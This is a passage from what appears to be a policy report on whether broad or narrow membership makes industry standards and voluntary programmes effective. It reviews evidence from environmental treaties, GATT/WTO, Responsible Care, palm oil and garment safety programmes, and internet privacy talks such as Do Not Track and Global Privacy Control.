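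Commercialisation can't explain all of the IETF's slowdown since 2001. Perkins (2024) reported that the median time to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2022, while documents stayed about the same length. The private-sector share was already above 80% in 2001, so it could rise by less than 20 percentage points. At 7.8 days per point, that would add at most 156 days, but the actual increase was 701. Perkins suggested two possible causes, accumulated technical complexity and the natural ageing of a mature system.

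Delay may also have some benefits. Simcoe found that standards that took longer to agree were later cited more often, with no such pattern among unendorsed documents. Argument may have improved the standards, or important standards may attract both more argument and more citations. In a later analysis of IETF records, Ganglmair and Simcoe estimated that 60% of proposals were good enough to publish but that only a third of the good ones survived review. They also found that authors learned faster whether an idea was publishable when the wider IETF community paid attention to it, a benefit of open participation that measures of delay don't capture.

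### Specific obligations and the number of countries that ratify

Treaties allow a more direct look at specificity because their texts and the lists of countries that accept them are public. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and counted its ratifications up to 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. The counts ranged from 1 to 180.

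A treaty counted as specific if it set quantitative targets, such as a percentage cut in emissions. This measure is narrower than the four-question test, but it captures whether a reader could tell what the treaty requires. The table gives the estimated change in ratifications for each feature, with 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Plausible range |
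|---|---|---|
| Quantitative targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance available to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to about +1,100% |

Specific targets deter countries from ratifying, though the size of the effect is uncertain. This gives some support to the claim that broad membership and precise wording are hard to combine. The study measures how the text affects membership, rather than how membership affects the text. But negotiators who expect targets to reduce ratifications by 30% have a reason to leave the targets out.

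Monitoring and enforcement had no detectable effect on ratification, and Bernauer and colleagues drew the hopeful conclusion that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken treaties to attract members. I put less weight on this finding than on the result for targets, if only because the uncertainty ranges include a loss of about a fifth of ratifications.

The provisions may also have been too weak for any government to worry about. Bernauer and colleagues could not rule this out because they recorded only whether a provision existed.

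Assistance had by far the largest effect. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has targets, monitoring and enforcement, yet 164 countries had ratified it by 2006. Industrialised countries also pay into the protocol's fund, which helps poorer ones phase out the chemicals. In Simcoe's model, this is a concession that keeps most of its value when transferred. A consortium might offer small firms free testing software or staff time, but is unlikely to have money on that scale.

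The climate treaties show another way to combine targets with a large membership. The 1992 framework convention, which set no quantitative targets, had 170 ratifications in the study's data, while the Kyoto Protocol, which did set them, had 109. But Kyoto's targets applied only to a listed group of countries. Many others ratified the protocol without taking on specific obligations, which is close to the design that Gilligan's model supports.

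The sample is selective because it contains only treaties that negotiators finished, leaving out any that collapsed because the members were too varied. Negotiators may also have softened the surviving texts to suit as many countries as possible. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledged both points and thought they had probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries.

Other researchers disagree about whether specific treaty terms attract or deter members. In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of the literature, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) called the results on treaty design patchy. They cite Leinaweaver (2012), who studied 55 agreements and found that precise targets were associated with more ratifications, supposedly because they made the commitment more credible. Spilker and Koubi (2016) found that stricter treaties deterred countries, but they used data from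 Bernauer's group and similar definitions, so their study is not a fully independent check. The larger samples suggest that specificity reduces membership, but the evidence is too thin to say by how much.

The comparison between treaties and consortia has two further limits. Specific wording may deter companies less than states, because joining a consortium often creates no legal obligation, whereas ratifying a treaty does. Ratification is also only the first step toward practical effect.

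### Trade agreements that deepen and trade agreements that widen

Trade agreements offer evidence on how the relationship changes over time. Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, tested whether cooperation was shallower in 234 agreements when more countries negotiated them. They link the number of countries to how much their preferences differ. In first agreements among groups of states, more countries tended to mean shallower cooperation. This trade-off was absent from follow-up agreements, which they attribute to what members had learned from the first one. It was also absent from deals between an established regional bloc and an outsider, where the bloc's institutions had already narrowed the differences among its members.

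If consortia behave in the same way, a broad group's first document is a poor guide to what it can eventually write. This inference is uncertain, because groups that reach a second agreement are presumably those whose members got on reasonably well the first time. The result for regional blocs is perhaps more useful, as it suggests that a large membership matters less if members first settle their differences in smaller groups, each of which then negotiates as one party.

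Neither this study nor the treaty studies measured whether anyone's conduct changed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) tried to measure this for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. It measures breadth by the number of member countries, and the outcome by how much more two countries trade with each other when both are members.

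They used a gravity model, the standard statistical tool for explaining trade between pairs of countries. The model controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and for anything that affected a country's total imports or exports in a given year. Using more than 680,000 yearly observations from 1948 to 2012, they estimated that GATT membership raised trade between two members by about 20% when there were ten members. By around 1964, when there were about 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO began with 98 members by their count and an effect of nearly 50%, but this too was statistically indistinguishable from zero by the time there were about 148 members.

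Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of consensus. The GATT's rules permitted majority voting, but members came to act only when nobody objected, which gave each newcomer a veto. This made it harder to negotiate new rules and also weakened enforcement, because a country could block an expert panel's ruling against it in a trade dispute. Panels responded by avoiding controversial issues, and by one count that Bearce and colleagues cite, countries fully complied with only two-fifths of the rulings in favour of complainants. Consensus can also weaken a consortium's guidance after the text is finished, if members must agree before anyone can be found in breach.

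The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the GATT result depends on the method of estimation. Under a second method, which also counts pairs of countries that did not trade at all, the GATT had no positive effect on trade at any membership size, so it had no benefit that could shrink as more countries joined. The WTO's effect still shrank as its membership grew.

A more basic difficulty is that both organisations gained members in nearly every year, so it is hard to separate the effect of their size from that of their age. Controlling for each country's trends does not solve this, because the benefit of membership may have declined for reasons unrelated to the number of members. Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, and the GATT's founders made the easy cuts first, so they might have run out of easy cuts even if the GATT had stayed at ten members.

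A founding member can also be the obstacle. The WTO's members gave up the power to block individual rulings, but each can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly until, by December 2019, only one judge remained and the court could no longer hear cases, which require three. A ten-member organisation with the same rule would have been just as vulnerable to this. However, pressure from the United States and the European Community also brought the negotiations that created the WTO to a close, after eight years of bargaining among a very large membership. The distribution of power among members, and the rules for using it, therefore seem to matter at least as much as the number of members.

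Bearce and colleagues also compared the two global bodies with preferential trade agreements, which are mostly deals between two countries or within one region. In their main model, these smaller agreements raised trade between members by about 50% on average, compared with 8% for the GATT and WTO taken together. With the second method, the effect of the smaller agreements fell to about 19%, and the global bodies had no measurable effect. This is the best evidence among these studies that narrow groups change conduct more than broad ones. But these estimates are for each pair of members, and a smaller effect across many more pairs could add up to more trade.

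### Who sponsors a label

Eco-labels are closer to AI guidance than treaties are, because the members are firms and joining is voluntary. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017) argued that the identity of a label's sponsor signals how strong its rules are, and van der Ven (2015) looked for the characteristics that go with rigorous and credible labels. The breadth at issue in this work is variety in who runs a label, which may be an industry body, a government or an independent group. This doesn't determine how many members a label has, since an industry-run label can have ten or a thousand.

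Comparisons of this kind can't show whether independent groups make a label's rules stricter or endorse only labels that are already strict. The outcome also covers only what the rules require on paper, so a label with strict rules would score well even if its members ignored them.

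## Measured effects of voluntary industry programmes

US chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, and satellite images show how much forest each Indonesian plantation clears. With records like these, researchers can check whether companies that join a voluntary programme then behave differently from companies that stay out. Industry associations run some of the best-studied programmes, while in others companies share control with campaigners or trade unions.

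### Separating a programme's effect from a selection effect

Suppose some factories join a safety programme and others don't. The table shows the average number of injuries per factory in the year before the programme began and three years later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Outsiders | 14 | 11 | −3 |

Members' injuries fell by 4 after the programme began. Outsiders' injuries also fell by 3, perhaps because of a new law or better machines, and members would probably have improved as much without the programme. Subtracting those 3 leaves an effect of 1 fewer injury, a calculation economists call difference-in-differences. The programme's managers could truthfully report the full drop of 4, or say that members have 5 fewer injuries than outsiders, but members already had 4 fewer before the programme existed, which is a selection effect.

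Even the figure of 1 depends on the assumption that members would otherwise have followed the same trend as non-members. If firms had already ordered safer machines before joining, the figure includes improvements that the programme did not cause. A firm may also join because it is in trouble and wants help or protection from criticism, which makes the programme look less effective than it is.

Researchers can partly correct for the differences between firms that join a programme and firms that don't. They can match each member with an outsider that looked similar before the member joined. They can also look for an "instrument", something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other influence on the outcome. Random assignment is better than either, but few programmes let researchers decide which firms take part.

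Industry groups usually publish results for their members but not for non-members. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), for example, reports that members have reduced the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017. That may be a real achievement, but nobody can tell how much of it the council's programme caused without the same figure for non-members.

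### Responsible Care: an industry on its own

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required every member to adopt the programme. In the 1990s it had about 180 member firms, which made most of the US industry's output by volume, and chemical executives filled its board. In this report's terms, its membership had high coverage and little variety.

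The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggests that narrow membership does not ensure precise rules. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require specific results. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the code on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and the association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for falling short.

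King and Lenox (2000) used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same industry. The firms that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than their peers, so selection put the programme at a disadvantage in the comparison. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

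When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. Their evidence that Responsible Care had no visible benefit is therefore stronger than their evidence that it did harm. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful.

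Non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, a comparison of members with non-members would count one of the programme's benefits against it.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt with selection more directly. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instruments based on a firm's other plants. For instance, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it shouldn't by itself change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling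 by 4% a year, so this is about four years of lost progress.

The size of that estimate is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered fewer plants, mostly found no effect on pollution per employee, with increases of 7–9% in several versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later version shows that the average member plant became cleaner.

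#### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same researchers got a much more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 serious accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction. They counted an accident as serious if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

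Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reports a higher raw accident rate among members (1.59 per 100 plants a year) than among outsiders (1.12). The estimated benefit comes entirely from correcting for the kind of firm that joined. The correction implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the outsiders' actual rate. That is hard to believe, and the estimated benefit is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual tests. Matching members with similar outsiders instead gives a smaller benefit of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, which is more plausible and would still be worthwhile.

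Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a programme with no sanctions might reduce accidents but not pollution because accidents are expensive for the company. Preventing them saves on insurance and liability, and much of the work is getting managers to pay attention, which an annual report signed by the chief executive can encourage. Cutting toxic emissions usually takes new equipment, and the law didn't regulate several of the chemicals, so a company that cut them might gain nothing. On this account, unenforced guidance can work where it draws managers' attention to what is already in the firm's interest.

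#### Adding outside auditors

The association announced in 2002 that members would need certification from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete a first audit by the end of 2007. This was about the closest the industry came to an experiment on assurance, because the association added outside checks while keeping its industry-only membership.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant effect on accidents. It also applied a model like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit from the programme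 as a whole, either because the early gains had faded or because other firms had caught up.

The most likely reason for the failure is that auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, whatever the goals were, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. The programme had also become less demanding relative to the law. Government rules covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013).

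King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a small association of US nuclear plant operators. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees (1994) judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute's membership was as uniform as Responsible Care's, so uniformity can't explain why their results differed. The regulator's involvement might, although the nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less with one another. Rees's judgement rests on a detailed case study, without the kind of comparison group that researchers had for the chemical industry.

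### Palm oil and timber: companies with campaigners

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil brings together growers, traders, manufacturers, banks, and environmental and social groups. It had 6,106 active members in 105 countries and territories, according to *Sustainable palm oil certification inadvertently affects production efficiency in Malaysia*, and is larger and more varied than any AI consortium described so far. It has banned clearing land with high conservation value since 2005, and outside auditors decide whether a plantation qualifies for its certificate.

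*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) used satellite data to compare certified plantations with similar uncertified ones. Certification reduced deforestation by about 30% between 2000 and 2015, according to a summary from UC Santa Barbara. The rules, written by a very broad group, therefore changed what some companies did, which is the third step on the ladder of practical effect.

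However, the benefit was narrow. Carlson and colleagues found no effect on fires or on the clearing of peatland, which stores a great deal of carbon. Most certified plantations were old and had little forest left to protect. Owners of heavily forested land had more to lose from the rules, and they mostly stayed out or waited until they had finished clearing. Carlson and colleagues called for certification to spread to forested regions, for a strict ban on using peat, and for routine monitoring of "clearly defined forest cover loss". The first change would widen coverage, and the other two would make the rules stricter and more specific.

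Clearing may also have moved to other land, which Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict studied in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research as finding that clearing outside Indonesia's official forest zone offset the reductions. This is a problem of coverage rather than wording, because only about a fifth of the world's palm oil is certified, and buyers or growers who dislike the rules can easily trade uncertified oil instead.

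#### Full compliance and no effect

Stigler and colleagues studied a different kind of voluntary commitment, individual companies' promises to stop buying palm oil from newly cleared land. By 2020, these promises covered about 83% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia. The researchers grouped 492 plantation concessions by whether the company that owned the local mill had made such a promise.

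| Share of forest cleared for palm oil each year | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner made a promise (328 concessions) | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
| Owner made no promise (164 concessions) | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |

Almost all the companies kept their commitments and would have passed an audit. Deforestation on their concessions fell by more than 90%, but it fell by nearly as much where no company had made a commitment. The difference of about 0.1 percentage points is far too small to distinguish from chance.

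Stigler and colleagues offer several reasons. Companies had already cleared most of the forest on their land by 2012, palm oil prices were low, and the government had restricted new plantations. Some growers without a commitment may also have held back for fear of losing future customers, in which case the comparison misses part of the benefit. The promises might still matter if higher prices make clearing attractive again. During the study period, however, even a promise that stopped all clearing could have lowered the rate by only about 0.6 points.

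If AI guidance recommends tests that developers already run, they can comply without changing what they do. Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence that the guidance worked, however broad or narrow the group that wrote it.

#### The same certificate in two countries

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting weight to its economic, environmental and social chambers, so companies can't outvote everyone else. In *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2018), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter matched certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and followed both over time. They could not rule out that certification had no effect on deforestation, but they added that it might have improved forest management in other ways.

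Forest certification had better results in Indonesia. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared certified and uncertified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that certification lowered total deforestation by 5 percentage points and made air pollution 31% less common. They found no significant change in fires and a slight increase in the area of small gaps in the forest. Le Velly (2019), in *Do forest concessions decrease deforestation*, described the wider research on this certificate as mixed and dependent on context.

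The council's global membership and its reliance on outside auditors were the same in both countries, so neither can explain why the results differ. Local conditions, such as how fast loggers were clearing uncertified forest and how well the government enforced its own laws, must account for much of the difference. One organisation's certificate can appear to work in Borneo and not in Mexico, so any single programme provides limited evidence, and a difference between two organisations in different industries may have nothing to do with their members.

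### Two programmes for the same factories

Bangladesh's garment industry is a better comparison. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Foreign clothing companies responded by forming two safety programmes, each meant to last five years. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was an agreement between companies and trade unions. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was led by companies, with Walmart and Gap among its members.

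| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, many of them European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
| Governing body | Equal numbers of company and union seats, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | Board led by member companies, with an independent chair |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Could unions enforce it against a company? | Yes, through binding arbitration | No |
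| Required repairs completed, by its own count | About 85% by spring 2018 | 93% by the end of 2018 |

Both programmes sent engineers to inspect factory buildings against a common technical standard, published the findings, required repairs by set dates, and told their members to stop buying from factories that refused. The Accord also required companies to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs.

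Companies and unions have sharply opposed interests, yet both signed the Accord, which set out each side's obligations and let either take the other to arbitration. In 2016 unions took two clothing companies to arbitration, and both settled, one for $2.3 million. The agreement counts against the claim that varied members can agree only on vague wording, but it was signed in unusual circumstances. Over a thousand people had just died, and the companies' labels were in the rubble. Unions had already been circulating a similar draft for more than a year, and only two companies had agreed to sign it.

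On the other hand, the Alliance reported at least as high a repair rate with fewer members, no union seats on its board and no arbitration. This is only weak evidence that union seats and legal force added little to the effect of inspections and the threat of lost orders. Each programme counted its own repairs, at different dates, and could raise its average by dropping the slowest factories. The companies chose which programme to join, so the Alliance may have started with better suppliers. Several hundred factories sold to members of both programmes, and their repairs count toward both rates.

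The two programmes also affected each other. Journalists and campaigners constantly compared the Alliance with the Accord, which gave the Alliance a reason to keep up. Nobody knows how the Alliance would have performed without a stricter rival. Still, the two programmes show that a company-led group and a company-union group can both get expensive repairs done when outsiders inspect the buildings and buyers are prepared to stop buying.

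#### A randomised trial

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, removed the selection problem for one part of the Alliance's work. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees existed mainly on paper. Boudreau randomly chose about half of 84 factories that supplied Alliance members for early enforcement of this rule and used the rest as a comparison group.

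Factories that faced enforcement complied better with the law, and their committees did more. Measures of factory safety improved slightly, with no sign of damage to productivity, wages or employment. Better-managed factories accounted for most of the gains. A lottery decided which factories faced enforcement, so the result can't be due to careful factories choosing to take part.

The trial is strong evidence that enforcement matters, but it provides almost no evidence about membership, because every factory in it already supplied the Alliance. The national legislature had also written the rule being tested, and customers checked that their suppliers obeyed it. A consortium whose members are the firms it wants to influence has no customers to do this checking unless it recruits them. In AI, large corporate or government buyers might do it.

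### A verdict on forty initiatives

The broadest criticism of multi-stakeholder groups is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) by MSI Integrity, which spent ten years studying them. The report covers 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, including the palm oil and timber certifiers. MSI Integrity's researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings, and read more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures. They concluded that these initiatives are not effective at protecting human rights, holding companies to account or compensating victims.

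A study of the standards of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives found that more than half mentioned or loosely encouraged a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Critics of broad membership would predict this pattern. Other findings show that most initiatives didn't require any unannounced inspections, and that 11 of the 18 that could discipline members published a list of those they had suspended or expelled.

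MSI Integrity argues that the problem is too little variety where decisions are made, not variety itself. As in the 2017 survey, few of the main governing bodies (13%) included the people whose rights were at stake, and those people never held a majority. Civil-society members were short of resources and usually needed corporate votes to pass a reform, which favoured the existing arrangement.

MSI Integrity's review can't show how membership affects results, because nearly all of its initiatives combine companies with civil-society groups and none is industry-only. Responsible Care suggests that an industry-only group can be just as vague and lenient. The review also doesn't estimate what would have happened to workers without the initiatives. Its main evidence on impact is that few initiatives had measured it. In the previous five years, only 5 of the 20 oldest had directly studied their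 effects on the people they were meant to protect. That justifies doubt about the initiatives' claims, but it doesn't show that they had no effect.

The review is more positive about what these groups do short of enforcement. It says they build trust between companies and their critics, spread knowledge and try out new approaches, and can help establish norms and reform policy if their standards are good enough. It recommends that governments regulate as well, and favours programmes that workers design and can legally enforce. The Accord is closer to that model than most of the 40 are.

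Bennett Freeman, a former US official who had helped to found or govern four of the initiatives, called the verdict premature in a reply on a blog that MSI Integrity ran with Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. He wrote that the founders had meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, not replace them. He also said that all four initiatives had "highly developed accountability mechanisms" that made companies show human-rights groups and other members what they had done. His examples included the Fair Labor Association, which deals with clothing and farm work, and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with government demands on internet companies.

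Freeman had a personal stake in these groups but was frank about their faults. He regretted that the Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board, and that a scheme for security guards at mines and oil fields disclosed too little to outsiders. He also conceded that it is hard to show a direct effect, especially when success means an abuse never took place. His reply shows that some groups with varied membership make their members answer questions, which is evidence for the second step on the ladder. Neither he nor MSI Integrity could show whether the companies would have behaved worse without those questions.

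## Case histories of consensus processes on internet policy

Groups that write rules for internet companies resemble AI consortia more closely than palm oil or clothing programmes do. Google, Microsoft, Meta and some of the same civil-liberties groups have taken part in both, and the technology changes while members are still drafting. The evidence on them is weaker, though, because it consists mostly of meeting records, resignation letters and interviews, with no comparison group of similar companies that stayed out.

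### Do Not Track

Advertising companies track people across websites, usually by storing small files called cookies in their browsers, and use what they learn to choose advertisements. Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short signal to every request for a web page to indicate that the user objected to this tracking. The signal did not block anything, so it was useful only if websites agreed on what to do when they received it.

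In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, set up a working group to settle the question. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, counted 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts. The main factions were advertising companies and their trade associations, browser makers, and privacy advocates. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, most other organisations paid $7,900, and invited experts paid nothing. Several advertising associations attended alongside their member companies.

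The chairs of a W3C group judge when it has reached consensus, but in this group nobody was sure whose agreement was necessary. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and invited expert, told Tene and Hughes that the chairs had at first wanted agreement from three blocs: the companies that tracked users, the browser makers and the user advocates. That would have given each bloc a veto. Later, members voted "+1" or "-1" online, as if a simple majority were enough. The chairs had no authority to write a compromise themselves.

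The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. At a workshop in April 2011, before the group existed, the organisers asked people to hum for the definition they preferred as a starting point. The options were all tracking, only tracking for targeted advertising, and a compromise that was broad but had exceptions. Support was evenly divided, but nobody objected to the compromise when the organisers asked which options were unacceptable. Nearly three years and 105 conference calls later, the group had a definition, but it depended on other terms still in dispute.

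Members also disagreed about engineering. A Yahoo representative argued that an advertising company separated data from the real person when it replaced the user's identifying number with a scrambled code. Mayer and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered that the data was still personal if someone could link the code back to the user. The group had no way to settle the disagreement.

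In 2012, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate over a setting that few people would ever change, but Microsoft's browsers had more than half of the desktop market. All six people whom Tene and Hughes interviewed described this decision as a severe blow to the negotiations. Mayer thought outside shocks could also help. Privacy advocates made concessions after Microsoft's announcement, and the advertising industry hinted at some when browser makers began to restrict tracking themselves.

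In July 2013 the chairs of the W3C's Do Not Track working group rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have limited how companies retained the addresses of pages a user visited, but let them keep recording the user's presumed interests, such as travel. Mayer resigned that month, and Peter Swire, one of the chairs, left in August. The alliance withdrew in September, complaining that the group still had not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent. Swire (2013) replied that the group had spent more of its calls on the alliance's text than on any other proposal, and that he saw no workable path to a standard with active support from both sides. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reports that some of the associations on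 the alliance's board stayed in the group.

The members who remained finished *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), which set out practices that a website could claim to follow on receiving a Do Not Track signal. All the major browsers could send the signal by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But W3C closed the working group in January 2019 without making either of the group's two documents a full standard because, as Jia (2019) wrote in the closing notice, "adoption has not proceeded".

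The group produced a technical specification and a separate compliance text, but websites did not adopt them, so the work failed at the first step toward practical effect. Critics of broad membership usually predict a different failure. An earlier W3C project, P3P, ended in much the same way. P3P was a format that let browsers read privacy policies automatically, and it took from 1997 to 2002 to write. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites posted bogus policies to get around the browser's cookie blocking.

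Opposed interests explain the delay better than the number of participants does. Unlike the sponsors in Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition, advertisers lost little by waiting, because they could keep tracking people while the talks lasted. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, argued that no result was a good result for them. That slightly oversimplifies their motives, since some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they worried more about rivals using the standard against them. Tene and Hughes recommended clear voting rules, a chair with the power to put decisions in writing, and the prospect of formal regulation if talks failed, but they did not recommend inviting fewer people.

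### Global Privacy Control

Like Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a signal that a browser sends to every website. Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University, and Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, launched it in October 2020 with about a dozen organisations, including the New York Times, Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The founders represented several kinds of stakeholder but did not include the advertising associations that had fought over Do Not Track, so they could publish a specification without those associations' consent.

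They also had a law to build on, since California already required businesses to treat browser signals of this kind as requests to opt out of the sale of personal data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) describes the current duties. A business that receives the signal must stop selling or sharing personal information linked to that browser within 15 business days, and must display whether it has done so.

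Regulators have enforced this. The cosmetics chain Sephora settled for $1.2 million in 2022 after it failed to honour the signals, according to George and Dargan's *Global Privacy Control*. The agency has since settled with the retailer Tractor Supply for $1.35 million and with PlayOn, a youth-sports media company, for $1.1 million, both partly over GPC. In September 2025 it began a joint enforcement sweep with the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut.

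At least a dozen states now require businesses to honour such signals. Louisiana will follow in January 2027 and Vermont a year later. California will also require browsers to offer one from January 2027. Alston & Bird (2026) reported that the agency's board voted unanimously in August 2026 to begin writing rules that would name GPC as an example of a valid signal. The settlements show that ignoring GPC can be expensive and that some sizeable companies did ignore it, but not what share of websites comply.

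| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | 99 participants from 42 organisations | Two founders and about a dozen organisations |
| Advertising associations | In the group | Not among the founders |
| What the user asks for | No "tracking", which the group had to define | No sale or sharing of data, which state law defines |
| Must websites comply? | No | Yes, in at least 12 US states |
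| Result | Browsers sent it, but too few websites adopted it | Regulators penalise companies that ignore it |

The two cases differ in every row of the table, so they don't show whether GPC succeeded because its group of designers was small. The legislature also decided which uses of data people could refuse, which was part of what the W3C group had failed to settle. Separating the effect of group size from that of legal backing would require a case in which a small group designed a signal with no law behind it, or a large group designed one that the law required websites to obey.

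Mozilla added the Do Not Track signal to Firefox in early 2011, months before the W3C working group first met, and left websites to decide how to respond. Few did anything. This suggests that the law made more difference than the size of the group, since a company that loses money by honouring a signal has little reason to care how many people designed it. The evidence is weak, though, because websites may have been waiting for W3C to say what the signal meant.

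### Facial recognition

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on the commercial use of facial recognition. The talks aimed to produce a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct", according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. Companies, trade associations and privacy advocates tried to reach consensus in open meetings. NTIA ran the meetings but had no power to impose a compromise.

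The NTIA talks on facial recognition broke down over consent. In June 2015, after 16 months, nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out, including everyone on their side who had taken part throughout. They explained in EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015) that industry participants had been unable to agree on a single concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission. The advocates could not get agreement even on what they considered a bare minimum, that companies people have never heard of should not identify them by name as they walk down a public street.

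Grant's 2015 *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, made on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, argued that companies had no incentive to accept any constraint. Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy scholar who also walked out, made a different complaint, reported in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. He said that most leading companies already left facial recognition off until a customer chose it, partly because of state laws, yet their trade associations defended a weaker position. If he was right, it matters who represents the companies as well as how many are included. An association may feel bound to protect its least willing member, like firm E in the five-firm example, and so accept weaker limits than most of its members would.

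An industry group responded to the walkout by listing what it thought everyone could still agree on: transparency, notice, data security, and control over sharing data with outsiders (AFP, *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech*, 2015). Those subjects make up most of NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, which the remaining participants agreed on a year later.

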